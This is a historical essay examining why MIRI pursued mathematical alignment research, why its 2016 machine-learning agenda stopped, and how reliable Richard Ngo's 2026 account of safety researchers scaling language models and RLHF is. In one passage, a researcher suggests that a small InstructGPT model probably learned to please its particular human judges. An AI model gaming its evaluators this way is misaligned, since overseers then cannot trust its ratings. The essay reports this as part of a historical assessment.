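Open Philanthropy's funding cannot explain why the field began with theory. MIRI made mathematics its main work in April 2013, more than three years before the first grant, and until that grant Karnofsky's best-known statement about funding MIRI was his advice not to donate. The later grants also don't fit well with the idea that Open Philanthropy's money drove the theoretical work. MIRI's work became less purely mathematical in 2017, the year its funding from Open Philanthropy rose sharply. MIRI received its largest Open Philanthropy grant in 2020, the year it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The money may still have kept some theorists at work who would otherwise have left. Other donors, such as Tallinn, could also have sustained the theoretical work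 before 2016, but Open Philanthropy's records can't show whether they did.

The grant totals make the case that Open Philanthropy's money turned the field towards machine learning look stronger than it is. By the end of 2017 it had promised the three machine learning groups about $38 million and MIRI $4.25 million, a ratio of nearly nine to one. But most of the $38 million was the OpenAI grant, and Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that part of that grant's purpose was to get Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. (He dated the grant to 2016 but told Patel to check; it was made in 2017.) Without OpenAI, the ratio falls to less than two to one, and one of the two remaining groups, the Berkeley centre, also did some theory.

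The timing also fits this explanation poorly. When the OpenAI grant arrived in March 2017, OpenAI had existed for more than a year, with $1 billion in pledges from other backers, and Amodei and his co-authors had already published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Google was paying for DeepMind's safety research. In *What just happened?*, Ngo himself says that Christiano's public writing supplied the main arguments that changed the alignment community's outlook. Open Philanthropy may have sped up a change that was already under way.

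The Berkeley grant is the most likely to have had a real effect, because it helped launch a new research centre. According to Dewey, researchers there were soon publishing on how to specify values and how to build machines that accept correction, both topics MIRI had proposed. The grant probably helped bring some of MIRI's questions into academic AI research, but not the mathematics that Dewey doubted.

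Dewey's post shows that Open Philanthropy wanted to bring in machine learning researchers. He expected most of the value of its technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and he thought MIRI's research was much less useful for this. To show that the grants brought researchers in, someone would have to compare recipients with similar researchers who didn't get grants, and see whether those without grants moved into AI safety more slowly.

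He also mentioned that MIRI could have expanded its research with more money alone, whereas other safety research often needed staff time as well. An extra million dollars in 2016 would therefore probably have funded more theoretical research. By giving MIRI only half a million, Open Philanthropy may have kept that research smaller than a more enthusiastic funder would have, unless other donors made up the difference.

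## Did MIRI choose theory for the reasons it now gives?

Since 2022, MIRI's leaders have said that they spent years on mathematics because they wanted to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI safely and thought it dangerous to build machines that nobody understands. They have also said that they came to expect there would not be enough time for the research. MIRI explained its work in public almost every year from 2014 to 2020, so we can compare this later account with the reasons it gave before it knew how things would turn out.

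### The reasons in 2014 and 2015

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, *MIRI's new technical research agenda*, MIRI called the work exploratory and cited two precedents. The computer scientist Butler Lampson had used toy models to study covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, two decades before anyone observed one in the wild. Researchers had also designed quantum algorithms long before anyone could build a large quantum computer. MIRI added that it preferred questions few others were working on. Formal verification of near-future AI, for example, already received significant funding.

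That last reason is about dividing up the work. An organization can think experiments are essential and still leave them to others, so MIRI's choice of theory does not show that it wanted the whole field to start with theory.

Soares gave a longer explanation in MIRI's July 2015 post. He said MIRI looked for problems that it could make mathematical progress on, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. He argued that trial and error would not be enough for a superintelligent system, because its designers would need unusually high confidence in its safety before they began testing it online. He also claimed that MIRI's results would be useful "no matter what architecture early intelligent machines take on". But he expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety and transparency. He did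 not say how much the theory would help if people built AI without such parts.

Jacob Cannell, who had published an essay on the brain the month before, asked in the comments why MIRI did not plan to test for safety long before superintelligence. He suggested that researchers could start with a population of a hundred childlike AIs and keep propagating the safest designs. Another commenter answered that a system shown to be safe with few resources might not stay safe when it got more.

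Cannell also thought that any useful AI would be a mass of approximations too complicated for formal analysis. Soares replied that builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules, could have said the same in the 1970s. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason with networks of probabilities, which replaced a whole class of improvised rules. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, while neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere.

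In his reply about expert systems, Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up the system and what it learned. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". An AI company today would have to give an answer much closer to the second. Soares had already warned that people were improving neural networks without understanding them. But if he or a colleague now remembered always expecting AGI to come from networks that nobody understood, this exchange would be evidence against that memory.

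His view was not unusual. Another person in the same discussion wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody sincerely believed that superintelligent AI built from deep neural networks was just around the corner. Someone replied in 2025 that this was "deeply ironic to read".

### An argument about what was on topic

MIRI also ran a forum for its own kind of research, and in 2015 a visitor complained that it had no room for practical work on AI safety. A researcher who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI replied that the forum would welcome a post on whether deep learning systems could learn human values, but not one on how well they did at standard machine learning tasks. So neural networks were an acceptable subject if the question was about safety.

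The visitor wanted MIRI to start with systems people already used. He wrote that a recommendation engine somewhere inside Google or Facebook was showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Learning to constrain such an engine by its makers' values, he argued, would help people now and teach MIRI something about the larger problem. The researcher agreed that such small-scale work would be on topic, but thought it easier to solve the problem first for a computer with unlimited power and then scale the solution down. The researcher mentioned Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before there were general-purpose computers. The visitor answered that Charles Babbage had designed one nearly a century earlier.

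They also disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. The visitor expected the first AGI in 10 to 15 years and said that a theory-first approach was useless until it was nearly complete. The researcher considered AGI that soon "fairly unlikely" and added that partial solutions might be worth having just in case, but "I don't really know a good way to make half-solutions."

This exchange is useful because neither person was raising money. Soares had told donors that MIRI's problems were worth solving however long AGI took to arrive. The researcher's replies suggest that at least one person doing the work favored theory partly because they thought there was probably time to finish it.

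### A second agenda, for learning systems

In 2016 MIRI began to work on machine learning directly. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked what design principles would keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as those systems became more intelligent and autonomous. They surveyed eight research areas and concentrated on two obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harmful behaviour even when the objective did not quite match the designer's intent. MIRI announced that half its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on this agenda.

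The agenda was meant for a scenario that MIRI considered unpromising. In a discussion under *MIRI update and fundraising case*, one of Soares's colleagues explained that it was based on the assumptions that there might not be much time before AGI and that AGI might not be much more principled than the deep learning of the day. MIRI was therefore preparing for neural networks in 2016, although some critics say it never did. But Soares described the agenda at the time as a natural result of hiring people with their own perspectives, not as a change of strategy.

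In August 2016, MIRI (2016) expected modest progress on the new agenda and made its two main topics, error tolerance and value specification, much higher priorities than before. A year later the agenda had lost most of its researchers. MIRI's 2024 history omits this agenda, going straight from agent foundations to the engineering work of 2017.

### Why the 2016 agenda stopped

MIRI never published a full explanation, so the cause has to come from comparing what each possibility predicts with what MIRI wrote and did.

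| Possible cause | What the documents should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI ran short of money | Cuts or a failed fundraiser | A bigger budget and a record year for donations |
| MIRI stopped expecting AGI to resemble machine learning | Less weight on such systems in its forecasts | More weight on them |
| Other groups took over the topics | MIRI leaving the topics to them | Less general outreach, and closer work with those groups |
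| The researchers left | Work continuing normally until they went | Two departures by July 2017, but low expectations in March |
| MIRI lost confidence in the agenda | Disappointing results before the departures | Progress below forecast in both main topics |
| MIRI had a better idea | Effort moving to something else | New research directions from early 2017 |

The first two can be ruled out. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that donors gave more than $5.8 million in 2017, over two and a half times the 2016 total, and that MIRI spent less than $2.1 million. MIRI could easily have paid for more work on machine learning.

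MIRI's forecasts had also moved in the agenda's favour. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, written that spring, MIRI's senior staff said they now thought AGI was more likely to come soon, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. They also thought it more likely that AGI would share features with existing machine learning systems. This was the situation the 2016 agenda had assumed. If forecasts alone had guided MIRI's research, it should have expanded its work on that agenda.

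The effect of competition from other groups is harder to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, but MIRI raised the priority of its own machine learning topics two months later, so the paper alone did not end that agenda. Because of the paper, MIRI decided to spend less time on general outreach and more on working with researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. MIRI preferred questions that few others were working on, so it may have found the agenda easier to drop as those groups grew, but it did not give that reason in its 2017 strategy post or its review of the year.

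The departures clearly mattered. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and four researchers had joined, and said that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result. In its later review, MIRI wrote that the researchers on the machine learning agenda had left "on good terms", and that their departure was the main reason it had spent less than planned. MIRI apparently still expected to be paying them when it drew up its 2017 budget, which is evidence that the leadership had not already decided to close the agenda and let them go.

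However, the agenda was falling short of expectations before they left. On 21 March 2017 Soares scored MIRI's progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). For 2016 he had expected a 3 in both error tolerance and value specification, but they scored a 1 and a 2. He predicted a 1 in both for 2017. By that spring Taylor herself was working with two colleagues on a different question, how idealized methods of prediction might give rise to agents with their own goals.

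Soares's scores are not neutral, because he was judging his own organization and scored each area by its largest single result, which puts a programme less than a year old at a disadvantage. But MIRI's older work had scored much higher by the same standard, with a 5 for 2016 in the area that included logical induction. Anyone deciding where to assign the next researcher would have noticed the difference.

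MIRI also reprinted the scores, and not all of them match. In the spring of 2017 it gave the 2016 forecast for that older area as a 5, but in its November 2018 review, which renamed the areas, the same forecast seems to have become a 3. MIRI said it had edited the predictions to fit the new terminology, but that would not explain a different number. The earlier figure is probably right, because in August 2016 MIRI had expected advances as important as those of 2015, which it scored as a 5. The mistake makes MIRI look as if it had beaten its forecast when it had only met it. The new categories also left no separate score for error tolerance or value specification, so the 2018 review alone does not show how far the machine learning topics had fallen short.

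According to that review, MIRI still considered the agenda's problems very important, but the agenda declined because MIRI had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The low scores and the pessimistic forecast both came before the departures, so MIRI probably didn't invent this reason afterwards.

Most likely, disappointing results weakened the agenda, the departures left it without researchers, and nobody rebuilt it because there were better prospects elsewhere. At least two of the four new researchers, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had already worked on the older mathematical topics in 2016. The documents do not show why Taylor and LaVictoire left, so it is impossible to say whether the agenda would have survived if they had stayed.

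### Deconfusion and new foundations

The better prospects were the research directions that MIRI started in 2017. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, dated the start of this work to about three years earlier, when his colleague Benya Fallenstein began its predecessor. MIRI was therefore already exploring it when the machine learning agenda began.

He explained the purpose as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful machine at a goal. He quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that without the idea of deconfusion,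 most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

The new work involved writing software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, not running experiments on the neural networks that other people were building. Soares did not expect any alternative it found to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He thought systems built on the principles of the day would remain too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made them much more robust.

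By 2018 MIRI had engineers, money and plenty of powerful learning systems to study, and it still looked for foundations. This rules out the simple explanation that it did theory only because it had nothing suitable to experiment on. Smarter-than-human machines did not exist in 2018 either, but their absence could explain the choice only if existing systems could teach researchers little about future ones.

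The 2018 post also contains unusually direct evidence that taste played a part. Soares wrote that, besides wanting humanity to survive, most people at MIRI were probably united by a taste for getting the foundations of the universe right, and that many "came in with this taste". Many had studied physics. He told possible recruits that, if their tastes matched, the problems would feel close to fundamental questions about intelligence and reality. MIRI's focus on theory cannot explain the taste of those who already had it when they joined.

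He offered this as a reason to expect good work, and it may well have been one, since people tend to do better research on questions they enjoy. It also makes it easier to believe that the researchers would have chosen different questions if they had enjoyed experiments, but it doesn't show that they would have.

### What non-disclosure did to the evidence

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most results private unless it specifically decided to release them. The gap in the record starts earlier, because by its own account MIRI had been withholding more results since early 2017. In its strategy post that spring, it said the new exploratory work would stay private until at least late 2017.

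Soares gave several reasons for keeping quiet. MIRI was in a hurry, and half-formed ideas would not help outsiders much. Writing for the public distracted from research. A better theory of alignable machines might also help people build dangerous ones, and researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this first. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* mentions only the worry about misuse and risk. A historian who relied on it would think MIRI kept quiet purely out of caution, when it had also wanted to work faster.

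He also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers, get outside criticism and raise money, because donors could not judge whether the work was worth supporting. Historians now have the same problem, since they have MIRI's descriptions of its main programme but very little of the work itself.

MIRI's descriptions of the research became much less hopeful over two years. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it would lead to a way to attack all the basic problems of alignment. By December 2019 MIRI was reporting "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

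The hopeful report is weak evidence about how the research was going. MIRI was using it to recruit engineers, and would probably have said much the same even if the work had only felt like it was going well. According to a footnote, several staff put the report together, and Soares's byline meant that he endorsed it and had written a good part of it. The admission of failure is much more convincing, because it made MIRI look worse to the people who had paid for the research.

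But outsiders can believe that the programme failed without knowing why. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI had carried it out badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas. A mistake in the theory would be evidence against MIRI's general approach, and would matter much more to the dispute over theory-first research. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need the code, notes and failed attempts, which MIRI has mostly kept private.

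The research that MIRI did publish is a poor substitute for the work it kept private. The private programme had been its largest focus for several years, and MIRI warned readers that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". The published highlights for 2020 included a new mathematical description of agents, a theory of reasoning for machines that cannot represent their true environment, and a survey of eleven proposals for building safe AI with existing methods. Someone who had only these publications might wrongly conclude that MIRI had divided its time between abstract mathematics and commentary on machine learning.

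Former staff can fill only part of the gap. Taylor wrote in 2021 that MIRI had told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. If so, even people who worked there may know little about what their colleagues tried. Taylor had also left by mid-2017, when the new programme had barely started, so her account is better evidence of how the secrecy worked than of the quality of the research.

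People who knew the work also disagreed about its value. Someone replying to *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* strongly defended early deconfusion work against several of Kwa's claims, but agreed that it was not obvious what to do about an opaque and possibly intractable problem. An outsider has no good way to judge who is right without the results.

### Did the reasons change?

MIRI did not use the word "deconfusion" in its 2015 defence, so the word could be a later justification for mathematics that had found no use. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) makes that possibility easier to check, because it sorts the arguments for MIRI's mathematics into four groups and records who made each one. The paper is based on a 2020 blog post by Rice, so most of the sorting predates ChatGPT.

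The most modest argument is that the research is useful in some way, whether or not it is the most important kind. Wei Dai said this of decision theory. The deconfusion argument is that nobody can align advanced AI while so confused about what agents are. The other two demand a precise theory and differ in what it must cover. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict how an AI system *x* will act. A theory good enough to build a safe machine has to make *P*(*x*) true for at least one advanced system, while a theory good enough to predict any machine has to make it true for all of them:

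$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

If other people build AGI from neural networks, a theory of the first kind would help only if they could be persuaded to build something else, whereas a theory of the second kind would apply to whatever they built. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised the second kind, though they thought some critics had assumed it. Demski had said that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but he did not necessarily claim to be working on this himself. For deconfusion, they quoted statements that Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Demski made between 2016 and 2018.

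Those quotations are too late to show what MIRI thought in 2014, but the 2015 post contains the same idea without the name. Soares wrote that until researchers understand a problem formally, "we can't be quite sure what the problem is". He also said that the resulting algorithms were a way to find the right concepts and were not meant to be run. So MIRI did not invent deconfusion as an excuse in 2018. The first argument in the 2015 post was the danger of machines that nobody understands, so MIRI was also making that argument before language models succeeded.

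Soares did become less ambitious about who would use the theory. In 2015 he wanted to give programmers tools for inspecting a superintelligent search process of any design before they switched it on. In 2018 he wrote that results such as logical induction had no practical relevance for machine learning researchers and were "not supposed to" have any. MIRI was then looking for an alternative to the method those researchers used. People who now explain the early mathematics only by the opacity of neural networks leave out the 2015 promise that it would be useful for any design. The success of neural networks has tested that promise more severely than any other part of the 2015 argument.

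The shortage of time became part of the argument later. MIRI shortened its forecasts in 2017, and in 2020 Soares said that slow progress was part of why he had lost hope. Both statements predate ChatGPT, so they give good support to the later explanation of why MIRI gave up. But that explanation poorly explains why MIRI began with theory, because in 2015 the forum researcher thought AGI was unlikely within 10 to 15 years.

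MIRI's most consistently stated reason for choosing theory was the need to understand a machine before trusting it, but its staff's taste for foundations could still have mattered more. What MIRI did after 2017 fits both explanations, because people with a strong conviction would have acted the same way as people who disliked the alternatives. It kept searching for principled foundations as learning systems improved, and when its programme failed in 2020, it said that its next projects would probably not resemble the research popular elsewhere.

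MIRI's 2024 decision to eliminate its agent foundations team is more informative. Abram Demski, who lost his job and began seeking funding to continue his research, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the cut was part of MIRI's change of strategy. An organization that did mathematics mainly because its leaders enjoyed it would have been more likely to keep the mathematicians.

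## A 2026 history of the field, checked source by source

While MIRI looked for foundations, other safety researchers took jobs at AI companies and experimented on the models those companies were building. In August 2026 Richard Ngo published a history of their work there, "Pragmatism and Pessimization", as part of his series *What just happened?*. He took part in some of the events, heard about others from colleagues, and read about the rest.

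Ngo argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI advance quickly. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, they made language models larger and then trained them with human feedback, which turned them into usable chatbots. They defended these steps as contributions to safety. Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether faster progress has been bad for the world, so his complaint is about trust. He thinks people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", should not have great power. He also says alignment researchers think more earnestly about their effect on the world than any other community of their size.

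Part of this can be checked without knowing anyone's motives. One group of researchers replied that about half of the many safety benchmarks they had tested were highly correlated with general ability. A company could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

### What Ngo saw and what he heard

Ngo says he was at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he was not at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models at the centre of his story. In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) described Ngo's work at OpenAI as governance and forecasting. For Anthropic, Ngo relies mostly on published papers. He uses six kinds of evidence.

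| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Anthropic presented its first chatbot research as work on alignment | What the company did and the reason it gave |
| A 2014 discussion | Amodei's exchange with Yudkowsky | What Amodei thought before OpenAI existed |
| Two journalists' books | In 2019 Amodei told Karen Hao he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to | His stated reason at the time, if Hao quoted him correctly |
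| Private remarks | A researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web" | Very little, unless the speaker confirms it |
| Ngo's memory | John Schulman of OpenAI gave safety reasons for WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet | Roughly what Schulman argued |
| Inference about motives | People who called language models the safer path were insincere | Nothing, unless sincere people would have acted differently |

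The papers are the most reliable of these sources, and one is relevant to why the field began with theory. In its first paper, Anthropic wrote that people who can address a problem directly need a good excuse for not doing so, and that alignment researchers used to have one because no general and highly capable AI was available to study. So a leading experimental lab accepted a version of the theorists' best-known defence before ChatGPT came out. Accepting it also suited Anthropic, since it implied that direct work was now possible. Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating the assistants itself to have something to align.

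The 2014 discussion is probably the conversation with Karnofsky held in October 2013 and published the following year. Ngo recommends it because Amodei wrote so little in public. It can't show why Amodei pushed for larger language models five years later.

Ngo's memory of WebGPT has some support. He recalls Schulman arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. In a reply to Ngo's post, someone who worked at OpenAI said he had told everyone involved that this was a bad argument. Because he was responding to Ngo, the two memories aren't fully independent, but he probably wouldn't remember disputing the argument if nobody had made it.

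In another reply, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, wrote that the company coached researchers on how to answer questions about existential risk. They were to call such talk alarmist, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and move on to health or climate. It took months of internal argument to change this. Public statements by DeepMind staff in those years are therefore poor evidence of how worried they were, and a historian who counted expressions of concern would underestimate their worry.

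### A vote, a paper and a book

While working on the post, Ngo reread an early criticism of AI companies by Adam Shimi and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was".

The vote was recorded at the time, but he is explaining it from memory. He thinks he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. That is believable and unflattering, but he now regards his former self as a sycophant, so he might give the same explanation even if he had voted that way only because he thought the post was badly argued. LessWrong doesn't show readers who cast which vote, so probably nobody else could have brought this one up.

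Ngo dropped his claim about the scaling laws paper in response to comments. The paper, which Amodei's team at OpenAI published in 2020, showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. In the first version of his post, he praised MIRI for keeping research private and contrasted it with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even this paper.

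One commenter answered that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it, and asked whether Ngo had any information to the contrary. Ngo said he had none, and that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and the paper's senior author. He suspected that the source was too charitable to Amodei, but agreed that his own claim was no longer strong enough to keep, and retracted it in the text.

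Ngo was right to retract the claim, even though the new evidence was thin. The six-month delay shows that somebody held the paper back, but not that it was Amodei, and the report that he opposed publication is anonymous hearsay. But Ngo's original evidence was only an author list, which can't show who wanted to publish. Earlier in the post, Ngo still treats Amodei's release of the paper as evidence that Amodei had no coherent plan. If Amodei opposed publication, that passage needs correcting too.

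The third correction concerns Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Referring to GPT-2, Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured the "aggressive scaling" that set off a race between AI companies. Ngo reports in a footnote that Christiano told him he had not supported the scaling. In the main text, Ngo goes further and says that, as he understands it, Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI.

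Christiano knows what he thought, but he said this after many of his colleagues had come to regret the race, so he had a motive to distance himself from it. Not supporting a plan also falls short of opposing it. Emails or meeting notes from 2018 and 2019 could show what position he took, and Irving might remember. Without such evidence, Mallaby's sentence is in doubt but not refuted. Ngo also relies on Mallaby for Irving's part in turning DeepMind towards language models. Mallaby's direct quotations from Irving are more reliable than his summaries of who favoured what.

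### The people who wrote things down

Ngo says he tells the story of the practical turn mainly through Christiano because Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and published his reasoning at length. Amodei was new to the field and published little about his views. Around 2018 he wrote a long document arguing that progress would come mainly from what he called a "big blob of compute", but he never released it. Ngo's impression is that Carl Shulman, who worked at MIRI in the early 2010s, had some similar ideas but didn't set them out publicly until much later. Ngo thanks Christiano for leaving enough of a record to criticize, and warns that other people influenced events in ways that are harder to trace.

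The warning matters because the distortion can be large. Suppose two researchers each made twenty arguments, four of them bad. If one published fifteen and the other published two, a critic reading everything they published would find, on average, three bad arguments by the first and less than one by the second. The critic might conclude that the first was the worse thinker, or the more influential, when the only difference was how much they published.

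By Ngo's account, Amodei led the effort to enlarge GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei may therefore have done more than Christiano to speed up AI, although Christiano's reasoning gets far more attention. Ngo also could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. This silence counts against Christiano because he published so much, but it would mean almost nothing for someone who rarely published. Ngo admits that he and most of OpenAI's other alignment researchers did no better at criticizing the company publicly, and says he singled out Christiano because Christiano was the most influential.

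Records also leave out people who chose not to pursue or publish an idea. A member of ACS, a research group in Prague, replied that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable. They thought the ideas were dangerous, so they wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. He remarked that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Another commenter suggested that researchers could publish a hash of such an idea, a short code computed from the text, and reveal the text once others had caught up. Readers could then confirm that the text had existed at the earlier date. Someone else pointed out that the author would still have to write up the idea well enough to show that it was good, which is a lot of work for something nobody will use.

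### The charge of rationalization

Ngo remembers people arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than DeepMind's approach, which relied on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Safety researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ngo calls this significant evidence that their argument was insincere, because people who were afraid of reinforcement learning would have been reluctant to pioneer a new use of it.

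However, he doesn't recall who first made the argument, and people can be insincere only about reasons they themselves gave. His pattern also combines the actions of different people. If Christiano did not support enlarging GPT-2, he worked on RLHF without endorsing the first half of the pattern. Irving fits the pattern better, because at DeepMind he started work on its first large language model and later led the development of one trained with RLHF. But even Irving could have been consistent, because DeepMind was using reinforcement learning to train agents in virtual worlds, and a person might reasonably fear that more than using it to adjust a model that had already learned from human writing.

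In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did between 2017 and 2020. He said he had held the underlying views since 2015, and that the simplest plausible way to align an AI involved people evaluating what it did. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps not work at all, partly because it is hard to judge the consequences of an action. He also told readers to reject any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. This is slight evidence of his sincerity, because someone who needed that association as an excuse would have been less likely to attack it.

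But he published this in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, and Ngo says that the first version did not mention ChatGPT. Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo cites OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF, as evidence against this. The people OpenAI paid to compare outputs preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

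The comparison is less decisive than it looks. In the sentence as Ngo quotes it, OpenAI describes the larger model only as GPT-3. Ngo added in brackets that OpenAI had trained it on good examples, citing a graph in the paper. Without that detail, the result would have little bearing on Christiano's claim. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that the small model had probably learned to please those particular judges. Ngo first thought this made little difference, then conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still finds it suspicious that Christiano, who had worked on the paper, neither discussed the result nor explained what was wrong with it. That is a fair criticism of how Christiano defended his work in 2023, but weaker evidence about why he began it in 2017.

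People disagreed about RLHF's effects from the start. One reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Another reply said that Schulman's team built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Neither reply is much evidence about motive, because sincere work can speed up AI and people can rationalize work that turns out to make no difference.

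In a reply to Ngo, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced AI, defended studying RLHF before more ambitious methods. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges. Marks wrote that if debate seemed to work, researchers who had skipped RLHF could not tell whether the human judgements alone were responsible. He recognized himself in Ngo's description and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He has an obvious interest in defending such work, but his argument shows that a person could have had a scientific reason to do RLHF first.

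Another commenter reported that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper. Someone then pointed out that he had actually praised a later paper, on summarizing text. He liked that the researchers realized their method would break down if they pushed it too far, and measured how far. Ngo called this surprising, and said it might move him a little towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet. Yudkowsky did not work at OpenAI and has rarely been generous about its research, so he had little reason to flatter it. But he was praising a measurement, which he could have done without thinking RLHF was a good plan for safety.

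### Telling rationalization from sincere error

A reader named Lukas asked Ngo how he could establish that people had been rationalizing. Ngo would have to show either that no honest weighing of harms and benefits could have favoured their work, or that their arguments were too bad or inconsistent to be honest mistakes. Ngo said he could not do the first, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. He wants the community to treat arguments that depend on such unknowable alternatives as rationalizations by default, unless the person has shown a lot of integrity. This might be a sensible rule for deciding whom to trust with power, but a historian can't use it to find out whether people were rationalizing, because it presumes that they were.

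The most useful evidence would be a case where a person's stated reason conflicted with their interests. Ngo gives one about Sam Altman, who argued that OpenAI should advance quickly to avoid an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could later let AI improve very suddenly. Ngo heard him say this in 2022 or 2023, and Altman also made the argument in a blog post. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. The plan contradicts the stated reason, and Ngo took it as proof that Altman had been lying. Altman might have changed his mind in between, but this is still much better evidence than anything Ngo offers about Christiano.

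The same test suggests that Christiano was sincere. Ngo had given him some credit for leaving OpenAI to work in government, and a commenter replied that Christiano had first gone to a small organization to do theory. A record from the time supports the commenter. Filan (2021) introduced Christiano that December as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Another commenter thought this move would be surprising if Christiano had mainly wanted to be near something big and important. Ngo answered that a few years at an AI company bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards doesn't conflict much with his view. That may be true, but if both staying and leaving fit Ngo's view, Christiano's career is weak evidence for it at best.

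Dates would also help. If Christiano's 2015 posts contain the views he described in 2023, he did not invent them to justify a job he took later. Amodei's unreleased document might show whether he wanted larger models for safety reasons or added those reasons after deciding to build them.

Private papers could still leave the question open, because incentives can change what people honestly believe. The ACS researcher argued that this is what usually happens. He wrote that few people knowingly accept money to do something they think will kill everyone, but that people's beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful. Ngo likewise places people on a spectrum between scheming and sincerity, and says prestige and money were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

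Detecting a shift like that would require comparing people whose incentives differed. One could find researchers who received offers from AI companies between about 2017 and 2020, and read what they wrote about larger models before the offer and a year or two after it. If those who accepted became much more favourable and those who declined did not, the job probably changed their minds, though some may have been persuaded by good arguments from their new colleagues.
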